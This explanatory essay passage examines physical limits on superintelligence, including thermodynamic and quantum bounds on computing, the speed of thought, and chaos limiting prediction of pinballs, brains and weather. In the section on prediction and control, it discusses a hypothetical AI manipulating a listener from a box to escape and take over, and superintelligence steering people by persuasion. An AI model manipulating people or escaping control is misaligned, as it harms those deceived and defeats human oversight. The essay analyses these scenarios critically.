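The case is weakest on technology. Carroll thinks the last discovery in fundamental physics to find a practical use was arguably the pion, a particle found in 1947. He expects that new particles will either decay almost at once or interact too weakly to manipulate, and finds useful applications hard to imagine. Here he is surveying the options he can think of, as Newcomb did, rather than deriving a result from a tested law. Some speculative theories predict heavy magnetic particles, called monopoles, that could make protons decay and so turn ordinary matter into energy. Nobody has found one, and making one would probably take about a trillion times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider. Still, Carroll's premises allow such particles to exist if they are rare, and they could be useful to someone who managed to collect them.

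If Carroll is right, an AI would have to invent with the particles and forces that physicists already know. That is not much of a restriction. Carroll compares knowing the laws to knowing the rules of chess, which does not make anyone a grandmaster, and he says that physicists still lack a cure for cancer and a full explanation of high-temperature superconductors. His argument supports the general claim's list of forbidden things, such as perpetual motion, but doesn't add new medicines or weapons to it.

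### How much confidence each kind of claim deserves

| Ground for the claim | Example | What would overturn it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Squaring the circle with ruler and compass | A mistake in the proof | Practically certain |
| A law tested where the claim applies, covering every design | A perpetual motion machine made of ordinary matter | An exception that all earlier tests missed | Extremely high |
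| A tested law, extended to untested conditions | A faster-than-light signal by any means whatever | A failure of relativity at extreme energies or distances | High |
| A law plus assumptions about designs or materials | Newcomb's case against large flying machines | A different design or a better material | That of the weakest assumption |
| No known method, or a long record of failure | Power from the atom, as of 1933 | A new method | Low to moderate |

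Most disputes about AI belong in the last two rows. Critics of molecular machines, for example, combine well-tested physics with assumptions about how engineers would build the machines. A hardness assumption is an unproved but widely believed statement that no fast method exists for some computing problem. It looks like mathematics but belongs in the last row, and researchers refuted two well-known hardness assumptions in October 2026.

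Centuries of failed attempts are decent evidence that the next human attempt will fail, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would fail. It could search far more designs than people have tried, and would by definition be better at finding the ones they missed.

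## Physical limits on computing and speed of thought

The second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion, also limits computers. Physicists worked out how while trying to resolve a thought experiment in which intelligence alone seemed enough to violate the law.

### Maxwell's demon

In an 1867 letter, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a door between two chambers of gas. Gas molecules move at different speeds, and the faster they move on average, the hotter the gas. The being, which later writers called a demon, lets only fast molecules through in one direction and only slow ones in the other. One chamber heats, the other cools, and an engine could run on the difference. The demon has lowered the entropy of the gas without doing any work, apparently just by knowing each molecule's speed.

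In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to an engine that works in a cycle, with a single molecule in a cylinder at the same temperature as its surroundings.

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the cylinder, which traps the molecule in one half.
2. It checks which half holds the molecule and attaches a weight to the partition on the matching side.
3. The molecule bounces against the partition, pushes it to the end of the cylinder and so lifts the weight. It draws heat from the surroundings to replace the energy it loses.
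4. The demon removes the partition and starts again.

A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the molecule's space doubles gives

W = kT ln 2.

At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The engine seems to turn heat entirely into work, which the second law forbids.

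Szilard saw that entropy must rise elsewhere in the cycle, but he did not say at which step, according to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025). The physicist Léon Brillouin later attributed the increase to measurement, since the demon needs light to see the molecule. Charles Bennett of IBM found a better answer, which he defends against critics in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011). In principle, a mechanism can record which half holds the molecule while creating arbitrarily little entropy, as long as it writes the record into blank memory. But the demon must then clear the record to return the engine to its starting state, and clearing it creates at least as much entropy as the engine removed.

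A demon with a large stock of blank memory could put off erasing its records, but it would gain very little energy from each bit it filled. To gain one joule, about the work of lifting an apple by a metre, it would have to fill 3.5 × 10^20 bits, or 44 billion gigabytes.

The philosopher of physics John Norton thinks that information has nothing to do with the demon's failure. His paper *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken* (2026) relies on Liouville's theorem, a result in mechanics which implies that no process can lower the entropy of a closed system that includes the demon. He also points to demons that have no memory to clear, such as a trapdoor on a light spring that only fast molecules can push open. The trapdoor fails because it is so light that heat makes it flap at random. According to Norton, every step of a molecular machine has to overcome such jostling, and making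 a step 20 times as likely to finish as to reverse creates entropy of k ln 20, or about 3k. That is over four times the k ln 2 that Szilard's engine was supposed to remove.

Bennett concedes that his explanation follows from the second law and so can't be independent evidence for it, but he values it because it shows where the demon must dissipate energy. The disagreement matters little for the limits on AI. Both sides agree that no demon can work, however clever it is, and the extra dissipation Norton describes is small compared with the energy wasted in any present-day chip.

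### The Landauer limit

Bennett built on a 1961 paper by his IBM colleague Rolf Landauer about the energy needed to erase information. Szilard's cylinder can also be used to derive that energy. The molecule stands for 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. To erase the bit, someone has to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. They can pull out the partition and push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. This is Szilard's engine in reverse, so it takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which passes into the surroundings as heat.

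Erasing a bit in any kind of memory turns two equally likely states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so at temperature T the erasure must release at least kT ln 2 of heat into them. This minimum is called the Landauer limit. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested it with a tiny glass bead that a laser held in one of two positions. As they erased the bead's position more and more slowly, the average heat fell towards the limit but not below it.

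A colder computer has a lower limit, since the limit is proportional to T. But cooling a computer on Earth saves no energy overall, because a refrigerator must pump the heat into warmer surroundings, which uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. The limit rarely matters for small calculations, but it does for tasks with astronomical numbers of steps, such as trying every possible encryption key.

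### Reversible computing

Landauer's argument applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because anyone who sees the output can work out the input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 doesn't show which of the other three pairs of inputs produced it. An ordinary chip loses information this way billions of times a second.

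Engineers can avoid the loss by using gates that keep enough information to run backwards. The Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores it to 0. In 1973 Bennett showed that any computation can be done in reversible steps. The computer works forwards to the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs backwards, which undoes its intermediate steps without erasing information.

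So the Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for erasing information, not for thinking in general, and a well-designed machine could erase very little. Avoiding erasure has three drawbacks in practice. It takes extra steps, which need time and memory. The heat from each step approaches zero only as the machine runs ever more slowly, except in idealised designs that would need perfect isolation from their surroundings. A computer that corrects its errors also has to erase the information about what went wrong, which takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. If Norton is right about jostling, each step of a molecular-scale reversible computer would also require the energy he describes.

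*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats the Landauer limit as a benchmark for machines that reuse and reset their memory. Although quantum computers use mostly reversible operations, *Bits per Joule*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they don't beat this benchmark once one counts the energy used to prepare, measure and correct their quantum bits.

### Limits on speed, memory and signals

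Even a computer that wasted no energy could not run infinitely fast. In quantum mechanics, a system needs time to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the old one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this time is at least

t = h/4E,

where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it could have. A system that runs through a long series of different states, as a computer does, can manage at most 2E/h changes per second. Each extra joule therefore adds at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. This is energy that the machine contains, and it need not turn into heat, whereas the Landauer limit concerns energy that the machine uses up. The bound holds for any design. Splitting the energy between a thousand processors makes each of them a thousand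 times slower, so the total stays the same. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies the systems that reach the bound exactly, and its results exclude anything in ordinary thermal equilibrium.

Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. His formula, mc²/h, gives about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of computer. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle and that his reasoning applied to sending bits rather than processing them. Margolus and Levitin's bound gives a figure of about the same size and is better justified.

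The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole would reach the bound, so any usable memory holds far less.

The speed of light also limits how quickly the parts of a computer can work together. A signal takes at least about 3.3 nanoseconds to travel one metre. Light travels 10 centimetres during one cycle of a processor running at three billion cycles per second. Roberts points out that the distance between chips grows with the area of a data centre, so a larger machine has longer internal delays.

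### The one-kilogram "ultimate laptop"

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applies these laws to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9.0 × 10^16 joules. Lloyd uses the faster rate of 4E/h, which holds for a system that flips between two states, and gets 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

He estimates the memory from the number of different states this much energy could take within a litre. That number would be largest if all the matter turned into light and other radiation at about 590 million degrees, which gives about 2 × 10^31 bits. Each bit could flip about ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the machine, so most of the work would have to happen in parallel.

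Nobody could build Lloyd's laptop. It would have to turn its whole mass into energy, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases, and hold that energy in one litre. The pressure would be about a thousand times that at the centre of the Sun, and no known material could contain it. Lloyd calculates that even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would give off heat at a rate of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Somebody would also have to control the state of every particle precisely enough to run a program.

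Lloyd gives a lower figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram holds about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored a bit and flipped 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. Even that would be extremely hard to achieve. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off about 160 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, so almost all of its operations would have to be reversible. Its memory would also be slow to read, since reading just 10^23 bits at 10^12 bits per second would take over 3,000 years.

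Nobody knows how close a working machine could come to these figures. Estimates of the brain's computing speed run from about 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, so even a ceiling a trillion times below Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter would be ten billion times above the highest estimate.

### How far present hardware is from the limits

For computers that people might actually build, energy efficiency is a more useful measure. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, puts the best chips of early 2025 at about 10^13 floating-point operations (calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers) per joule. It cites an estimate that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times more efficient.

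The note uses the Landauer limit to estimate how much a different technology might add. At this limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. The note assumes that each calculation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses at least eight bits, which the note rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, three million times the 2025 figure. Reversible chips could in principle do better. Chips have improved since the note appeared, but a chip four times as efficient would have closed only about 0.6 orders of magnitude of the 6.5 between the 2025 figure and the limit.

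Forethought also estimates how much more computing the world could do by other means. Building more chips and powering them with sunlight that reaches the Earth could add about five orders of magnitude, and capturing the Sun's entire output could add another nine. Better software could add about twelve. The software figure is the weakest, because it rests on guesses about how efficiently people learn and on an assumption about the training of GPT-6, which did not yet exist. No law of physics limits how good an algorithm can be, though mathematical theorems set limits for particular problems.

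The brain is also far from the Landauer limit. It uses about 20 watts, or 6 × 10^8 joules a year. If it carries out 10^15 operations per second and each erases one bit, the minimum is about 90 joules a year, so the brain uses about seven million times the minimum. If it carries out 10^18 operations per second, it uses about seven thousand times the minimum.

An AI can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A data centre that delivered a gigawatt to 2025-era chips could carry out 10^22 calculations per second, equal to ten thousand to ten million brains by the same estimates. Energy limits therefore do not hold machines near the human level, although a machine that matches the brain's count of operations also needs the right program to be intelligent.

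### Thinking 10,000 times faster

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person. By their figures, the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, at least ten million times as often. Yudkowsky and Soares then assume that it takes a thousand transistor switchings in sequence to do the work of one firing, which reduces the ratio to 10,000. At that speed, a year's thinking would take 53 minutes.

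Yudkowsky and Soares say that the thousand steps cover only the effect of a neuron's pulse on other cells. They are not an estimate of what it takes to simulate a neuron, because they leave out the calculation that determines whether it fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that calculation took well over a thousand more steps in sequence, but nobody knows the number, and the computer's speed advantage depends heavily on it. With 100,000 steps per firing, the advantage would shrink to a hundredfold. Some neurons also fire several hundred times a second, which would make the advantage a few times smaller still, though most fire much less often.

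The comparison also leaves out the time it takes to move data. A language model has to fetch its stored numbers from memory for every piece of text it writes. Nvidia's B200 chip, for example, needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, long enough for a fast neuron to fire twice. Engineers can spread a model over many chips so that each has less to read, but then the chips have to wait for each other. Large chatbots write tens to hundreds of words a second, while people speak two or three. That advantage is large but much smaller than 10,000-fold, so the switching speed of transistors doesn't show that an AI could think 10,000 times faster on existing hardware.

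However, physics does seem to permit thinking 10,000 times faster than a human. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster with the same relative delays must get its signals across in 150 nanoseconds, and light travels 45 metres in that time. The table extends the calculation to the millionfold and billionfold speeds that Yudkowsky and Soares also mention. Its power figures assume that a brain at normal speed performs 10^15 operations per second, and they would all be a thousand times higher if the true number is 10^18.

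| Speed relative to a human | Greatest width with brain-like delays | Power with 2025 chips | Power at the Landauer limit, ten erasures per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 45 metres | 1 megawatt | 0.3 watts |
| 1 million times | 45 centimetres | 100 megawatts | 33 watts |
| 1 billion times | 0.45 millimetres | 100 gigawatts | 33 kilowatts |

A mind 10,000 times as fast as a human's would fit in a large hall and use as much power as a small data centre, or a large one on the higher estimate. A mind a million times as fast would need much better chips than today's, but the physical bounds allow it. A billionfold speedup is doubtful, because a cube 0.45 millimetres wide that gave off 33 kilowatts would shine over 400 times as intensely as the surface of the Sun. Reversible computing could reduce the heat, but it saves most when it runs slowly. A mind that fast would probably need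 a design that depends much less than a brain does on signals from one side to the other.

Delays also limit how far a fast mind can spread out. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, so a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 67 milliseconds to reach it. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's would experience that as about 11 minutes, and would wait at least 22 minutes for a reply. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so both waits would be 50% longer. An AI with parts on several continents would therefore work more like a group of colleagues exchanging letters than like a single brain. It could still divide up work, as large human organisations did when letters took weeks.

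### Is superintelligence like perpetual motion?

Neil Lawrence, who studies machine learning at the University of Cambridge, thinks thermodynamics gives a reason to doubt superintelligence itself. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (November 2025), he imagined the car makers of 1925 all investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel. He suspects that investors in superintelligence are making the same mistake. The second law rules out motion without a rise in entropy, and he hopes to find a similar law for intelligence. He is encouraged by Maxwell's demon, which shows that an intelligent being's decisions must have some connection to entropy.

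Lawrence has not yet derived such a law, and he says he is still far from doing so. The paper he released that week, *The Inaccessible Game* (2025), describes an abstract system that nobody outside it can observe. He assumes that the entropies of its separate parts always add up to the same total, and that the entropy of the whole rises as fast as this constraint allows. From these assumptions he derives equations like those physicists use for systems with friction. The paper is about how information might behave in such a system and sets no limit on intelligence.

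He was more specific in a March 2026 talk, *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, which lists four limits he says superintelligence violates. Learning can't be infinitely fast, memory is finite, computation uses energy, and perfect efficiency is impossible. The first limit comes from the Cramér-Rao bound in statistics, which limits how precise an estimate can be for a given amount of data. For example, it would take anyone about 2,500 tosses to measure the bias of a nearly fair coin with a typical error of one percentage point.

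All four limits are real, but a superintelligence as usually defined doesn't violate any of them. A machine could outperform tens of thousands of experts while learning at a finite rate, having finite memory and using a lot of electricity. By Lawrence's own figures, the brain operates about a million times above the Landauer limit, so the limit allows performance far above the human level.

The comparison with perpetual motion fails for the same reason. Thermodynamics forbids an engine that runs without a source of energy, but it allows engines far more efficient than those of any given period. The first practical steam engines turned less than one per cent of their fuel's energy into work, and the best gas power stations now manage over 60 per cent. A superintelligence would be like a much more efficient engine, which physics allows.

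In a footnote to the November post, Lawrence narrows his criticism to a "superintelligence singularity". If that means growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, he is right that it is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect growth in any finite system to slow long before that point. But an AI could far exceed people without growing forever.

Elsewhere Lawrence has put the idea more cautiously. In the January 2026 post *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, he asks whether one could prove an impossibility theorem for demon-like intelligences, and says he doesn't know. He adds that the thermodynamic limits on information hardly matter at everyday scales. In the October 2026 talk *Information and Intelligence*, he posed the comparison with perpetual motion as a question and concluded only that intelligence has thermodynamic requirements and that information processing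 has physical limits. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) derives lower bounds on the energy that an intelligent system must use. Such bounds limit the intelligence possible with a given energy supply, and an AI with more energy has a higher limit.

Another of Lawrence's arguments doesn't depend on thermodynamics. In his June 2026 talk *The Inaccessible Game*, he contrasts people, who share about 2,000 bits a minute, with machines, which can share billions of bits a second. He thinks this limit forces people to build deep models of the world and of each other, and that machines without it may never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI models trained on human writing already seem able to reason with human concepts, though the researchers aren't sure this is enough. If Lawrence is right, fast machines may understand the world differently from people, and perhaps less well in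 some ways. This is a claim about how minds develop, which no law of physics settles but experiments with AI systems can test.

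## Limits on predicting the world

A very fast and efficient computer might still be unable to work out what will happen next week. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the state of every object, and could analyse all of it. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intellect. A superintelligence that came close to this could trace the consequences of each possible action for years ahead and pick the best one.

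### How small errors grow

Laplace assumed that the present state of the world fixes its future. Quantum mechanics casts doubt on this, since nobody can predict when a given atom will decay. But the intellect he imagined would struggle to predict even a fully deterministic world. Nobody can measure the present perfectly, so forecasters count on approximate measurements to give approximately correct predictions. In a chaotic system, those predictions soon fail because small uncertainties grow exponentially. Chaos requires no randomness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a property of deterministic mathematical models.

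Suppose that an error starts at size δ₀ and grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each interval τ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov time. After a time t, its size is

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(t/τ).

If a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches size Δ, it lasts for a time

T = τ ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, large gains in precision extend the forecast only a little. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about 7τ, and a million times more precisely about 14τ. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, build a general argument about superintelligence on these logarithmic returns. They point out that intelligence can't make up for the missing precision. A better mind can avoid mistakes in the calculation, but it still has to start from some measurement.

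How much chaos limits prediction depends on the Lyapunov time, τ. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but their Lyapunov time is about five million years, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that the slow churning of the Earth's mantle has a Lyapunov time of at least 100,000 years. Chaos in the mantle therefore doesn't explain why nobody can predict earthquakes.

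### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works out an example in which errors grow very fast. A ball moves without friction among three discs at the corners of a triangle. The discs each have radius R and are at least a distance L apart. He compares two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart.

1. A ball whose path passes a distance b from the centre of a disc hits the disc at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The two balls therefore hit at angles that differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ), which is at least db/R.
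2. Each ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so the directions of the two balls now differ by 2dθ.
3. The balls travel at least a distance L to the next disc. By then they are at least 2L dθ apart, which is at least (2L/R) db.

With R = 2 centimetres and L = 5 centimetres, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. In 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit the next disc in the middle while the other missed it.

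Predicting 12 more bounces would require 244 million times more precision. The starting error could be no larger than 4 × 10^-19 metres, about one four-thousandth of the width of a proton.

| Error at launch | For comparison | Bounces until the error reaches about 2.4 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 metres | The width of a hair | About 3 |
| 10^-7 metres | A virus | About 8 |
| 10^-10 metres | An atom | 12 |
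| 10^-17 metres | Rough quantum limit for an 80-gram ball | About 22 |
| 4 × 10^-19 metres | A four-thousandth of a proton | 24 |

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. But the principle only sets a minimum for the uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in momentum, so a heavy object can have very small errors in both position and speed. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, balancing the two leaves an error of around 10^-17 metres, which is enough for about 22 bounces. The correction changes the conclusion very little, since precision ten million times finer adds only ten bounces. Atomic size may still be a realistic limit for a real table, because atoms in the discs vibrate by around a tenth of their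 own width.

### Prediction and control

Heninger's description of professional pinball suggests, contrary to his own claim, that an agent can plan a strategy that works consistently even if it cannot predict what will happen. Good players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They keep the ball away from the parts of the table where it would bounce chaotically. The calculation shows how long anyone can predict the path of a ball that nobody touches, so it is little help in estimating how many points a player can score.

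A player who was allowed to steer the ball between the discs could do even better. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce, and a magnet corrects its path. The error grows to half a millimetre by the next disc, and the magnet then corrects it again. At one metre per second, the magnet has about a twentieth of a second for each correction. A tenth of a millimetre would be precise enough for 12,000 bounces as well as for 12, whereas predicting the bounces in advance would require five times the precision for each extra bounce.

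Physicists have used this method in laboratories for decades. The *Physics Today* review article *Controlling Chaos* explains that feedback can often make a chaotic system behave as desired, and that chaos can even be an advantage. When small pushes have large effects, an agent needs very little force. NASA engineers used this sensitivity in the 1980s to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet it was never designed to visit, with small amounts of fuel and several passes by the Moon.

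AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) explains that to control a chaotic system, the controller must act faster than the Lyapunov time and be able to push the system in the same ways as the disturbances that chaos amplifies. An agent that loses contact with the system soon loses control of it.

Other methods need neither long-range prediction nor constant correction. One is to rely on statistics. After many bounces, a pinball is about equally likely to leave through any of the three gaps between the discs, and a player can know this without knowing where any particular ball will go. Casinos make money from roulette in the same way. Another method is to choose a plan that works whatever happens. A player who blocks the gap between the flippers doesn't have to predict where the ball will come down. A third is to try many times. If each ball has an independent one-in-ten chance of hitting a target,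 at least one of 20 balls will hit it 88% of the time.

Chaos does rule out plans in which an AI must predict many chaotic processes in a row. AI Impacts describes a story told in AI safety circles, in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and ends with the AI controlling tiny factories that can kill everyone. The plan would require those predictions if the AI could not observe or correct anything along the way. AI Impacts reasonably calls such a plan ridiculous, but adds that few people's worries about AI depend on it.

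### Predicting and steering people

Heninger and Johnson question the broader assumption that a superintelligence would be much better than humans at almost every task. In their view, there is little room to improve on humans when a task is so easy that people already do it nearly perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that no intelligence can do it well, like predicting the path of a pinball. Chess falls in between, since computers have played it better than the best humans since 1997.

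They suspect that some human behaviour belongs with the pinball. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can predict a chaotic system in detail for long, however intelligent they are.
2. Some processes in the human brain are chaotic.
3. So nobody can predict some aspects of human behaviour.
4. To control a person precisely over a long time, an AI would need to predict how the person will respond.
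5. So even a superintelligence would be limited in how precisely it could steer people.

Premise 1 is a mathematical result for simple systems such as the idealised pinball table, provided the starting error is not zero. Heninger and Johnson say it is much harder to prove that messy systems with many variables are chaotic.

There is good evidence for premise 2 in small parts of the nervous system. AI Impacts cites an experiment in which researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and humans. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. Many simple mathematical systems become chaotic through the same series of doublings. In a small network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty doubled every five to ten milliseconds.

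The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is mixed. Researchers disagree about whether normal electrical recordings from the scalp show chaos or just noise. The recordings are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but seizures are not typical brain behaviour. AI Impacts also knows of no evidence that the human brain amplifies quantum effects from single molecules, though some birds appear to do so when they sense the Earth's magnetic field. Heninger and Johnson therefore call it "likely" that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but only "plausible" that some human abilities depend on amplified atomic uncertainty.

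AI Impacts argues that even the most accurate simulated copy of a person's brain that is physically possible would stop matching the chaotic parts of the original within about a second. If so, an AI could not find out exactly how a person would respond to its words by trying them on a copy first. It could still run the copy many times and choose the words that worked most often. This would fail if the odds themselves changed chaotically, which AI Impacts considers possible but does not claim to have shown.

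Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Salespeople and con artists persuade people without predicting what any neuron will do, because they only need to know what tends to work. They can also change course after every reply. Complete control of a brain might well require atom-sized corrections inside it, as AI Impacts suggests, but talking someone into sending money does not. AI Impacts proposed studying the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed, but said it had not yet done so. Researchers have since measured how well AI systems persuade people, which is a more direct test than any argument from chaos.

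Chaos may also reduce the value of intelligence in long-range planning. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps most with short-term goals. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that people assisted by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic conditions and people are bad at many things that are perfectly predictable. The Swedish data may show only that chief executives need other qualities, such as charisma.

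### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the chaotic system that people have tried hardest to predict. Detailed forecasts are now useful for about ten days. After that, according to Heninger and Johnson, they are less accurate than the historical averages for the place and season.

Many scientists put the ultimate limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days, so they would grow eightfold in 15 days.

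In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that no improvement in measurement could push the limit back indefinitely. Errors in small features of the weather, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms, and they spread to larger and larger features. In the simplest version of the theory, the time an error takes to spread from swirls of air of one size to swirls twice as large is proportional to the size raised to the power 2/3. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest swirl they can measure, they gain only 63% as much extra time as from the previous halving. If the first halving gains one day, then all possible halvings together gain

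1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7 days.

Atmospheric scientists call this the "real" butterfly effect. It is a stricter limit than the one on pinball, where every fivefold improvement in precision makes one more bounce predictable.

Lorenz's model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, as he later acknowledged, so it can't show exactly where the limit lies. Vonich and Hakim list later estimates from more realistic models. One group found in 2019 that cutting the errors in today's starting data by 90% would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other experiments, researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost identical starting points. It took about 17 days in the middle latitudes, and more than 20 in the tropics, for the two runs to differ as much as the weather on two unrelated days.

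### What AI weather models have shown

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather rather than from the equations of physics. They beat the best conventional models on many measures for up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Their forecasts still fall within the two-week limit on predicting the weather.

Vonich and Hakim used one of these models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to question the limit. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and compared each forecast with the actual weather. They then calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would reduce the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, first matching two days of weather and then gradually longer periods. The final changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in weather data.

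At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error on average, and all 732 had at least 77% less. The average reduction makes the typical error about 63% smaller. For 61 starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and matched 32 days of weather. These forecasts met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days and still showed some skill after 33.

The method cannot forecast next month's weather because it requires observations of that weather. Vonich and Hakim claim that suitable starting conditions exist, whether or not anyone could find them in time. They argue that if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions should have worked for a month.

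Vonich and Hakim's result calls for caution because many of their changes to the starting conditions compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When they put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day. If the changes had only corrected mistakes in the weather data, they should have helped other models almost as much.

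A follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), makes the original result harder to interpret. Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the weather on 36 occasions. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. They also tried adjusting both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. The new starting conditions alone then reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. Vonich and Hakim now say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real correction and how much is overfitting, in which a model matches the details of one case without capturing what caused them. They add that this raises doubts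 about their earlier reading of the 30-day result.

Another objection is that AI weather models don't show the butterfly effect. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales, as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors. The test covered only one five-day period in June 2021, though other researchers have found the same problem in other models.

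Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast features of the weather. They tested this on a simple chaotic system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model that was given only widely spaced values of the slow variables forecast them well, but its errors grew about eight times too slowly. A model with the same design that was given everything reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the hourly version for only 2.0 days. However, the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, so some of that loss may come from the model's own errors building up over those steps.

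If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, GraphCast learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one, and its long forecasts are weak evidence about the real limit on forecasting. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than scientists thought, in which case an AI model loses little by leaving them out. Their forecasts matched real weather rather than another simulation, which supports their view. But their method can fit a month of known weather by adjusting millions of numbers, so it needs to be tested on weather that wasn't used in the fitting, and it has not yet passed such a test.

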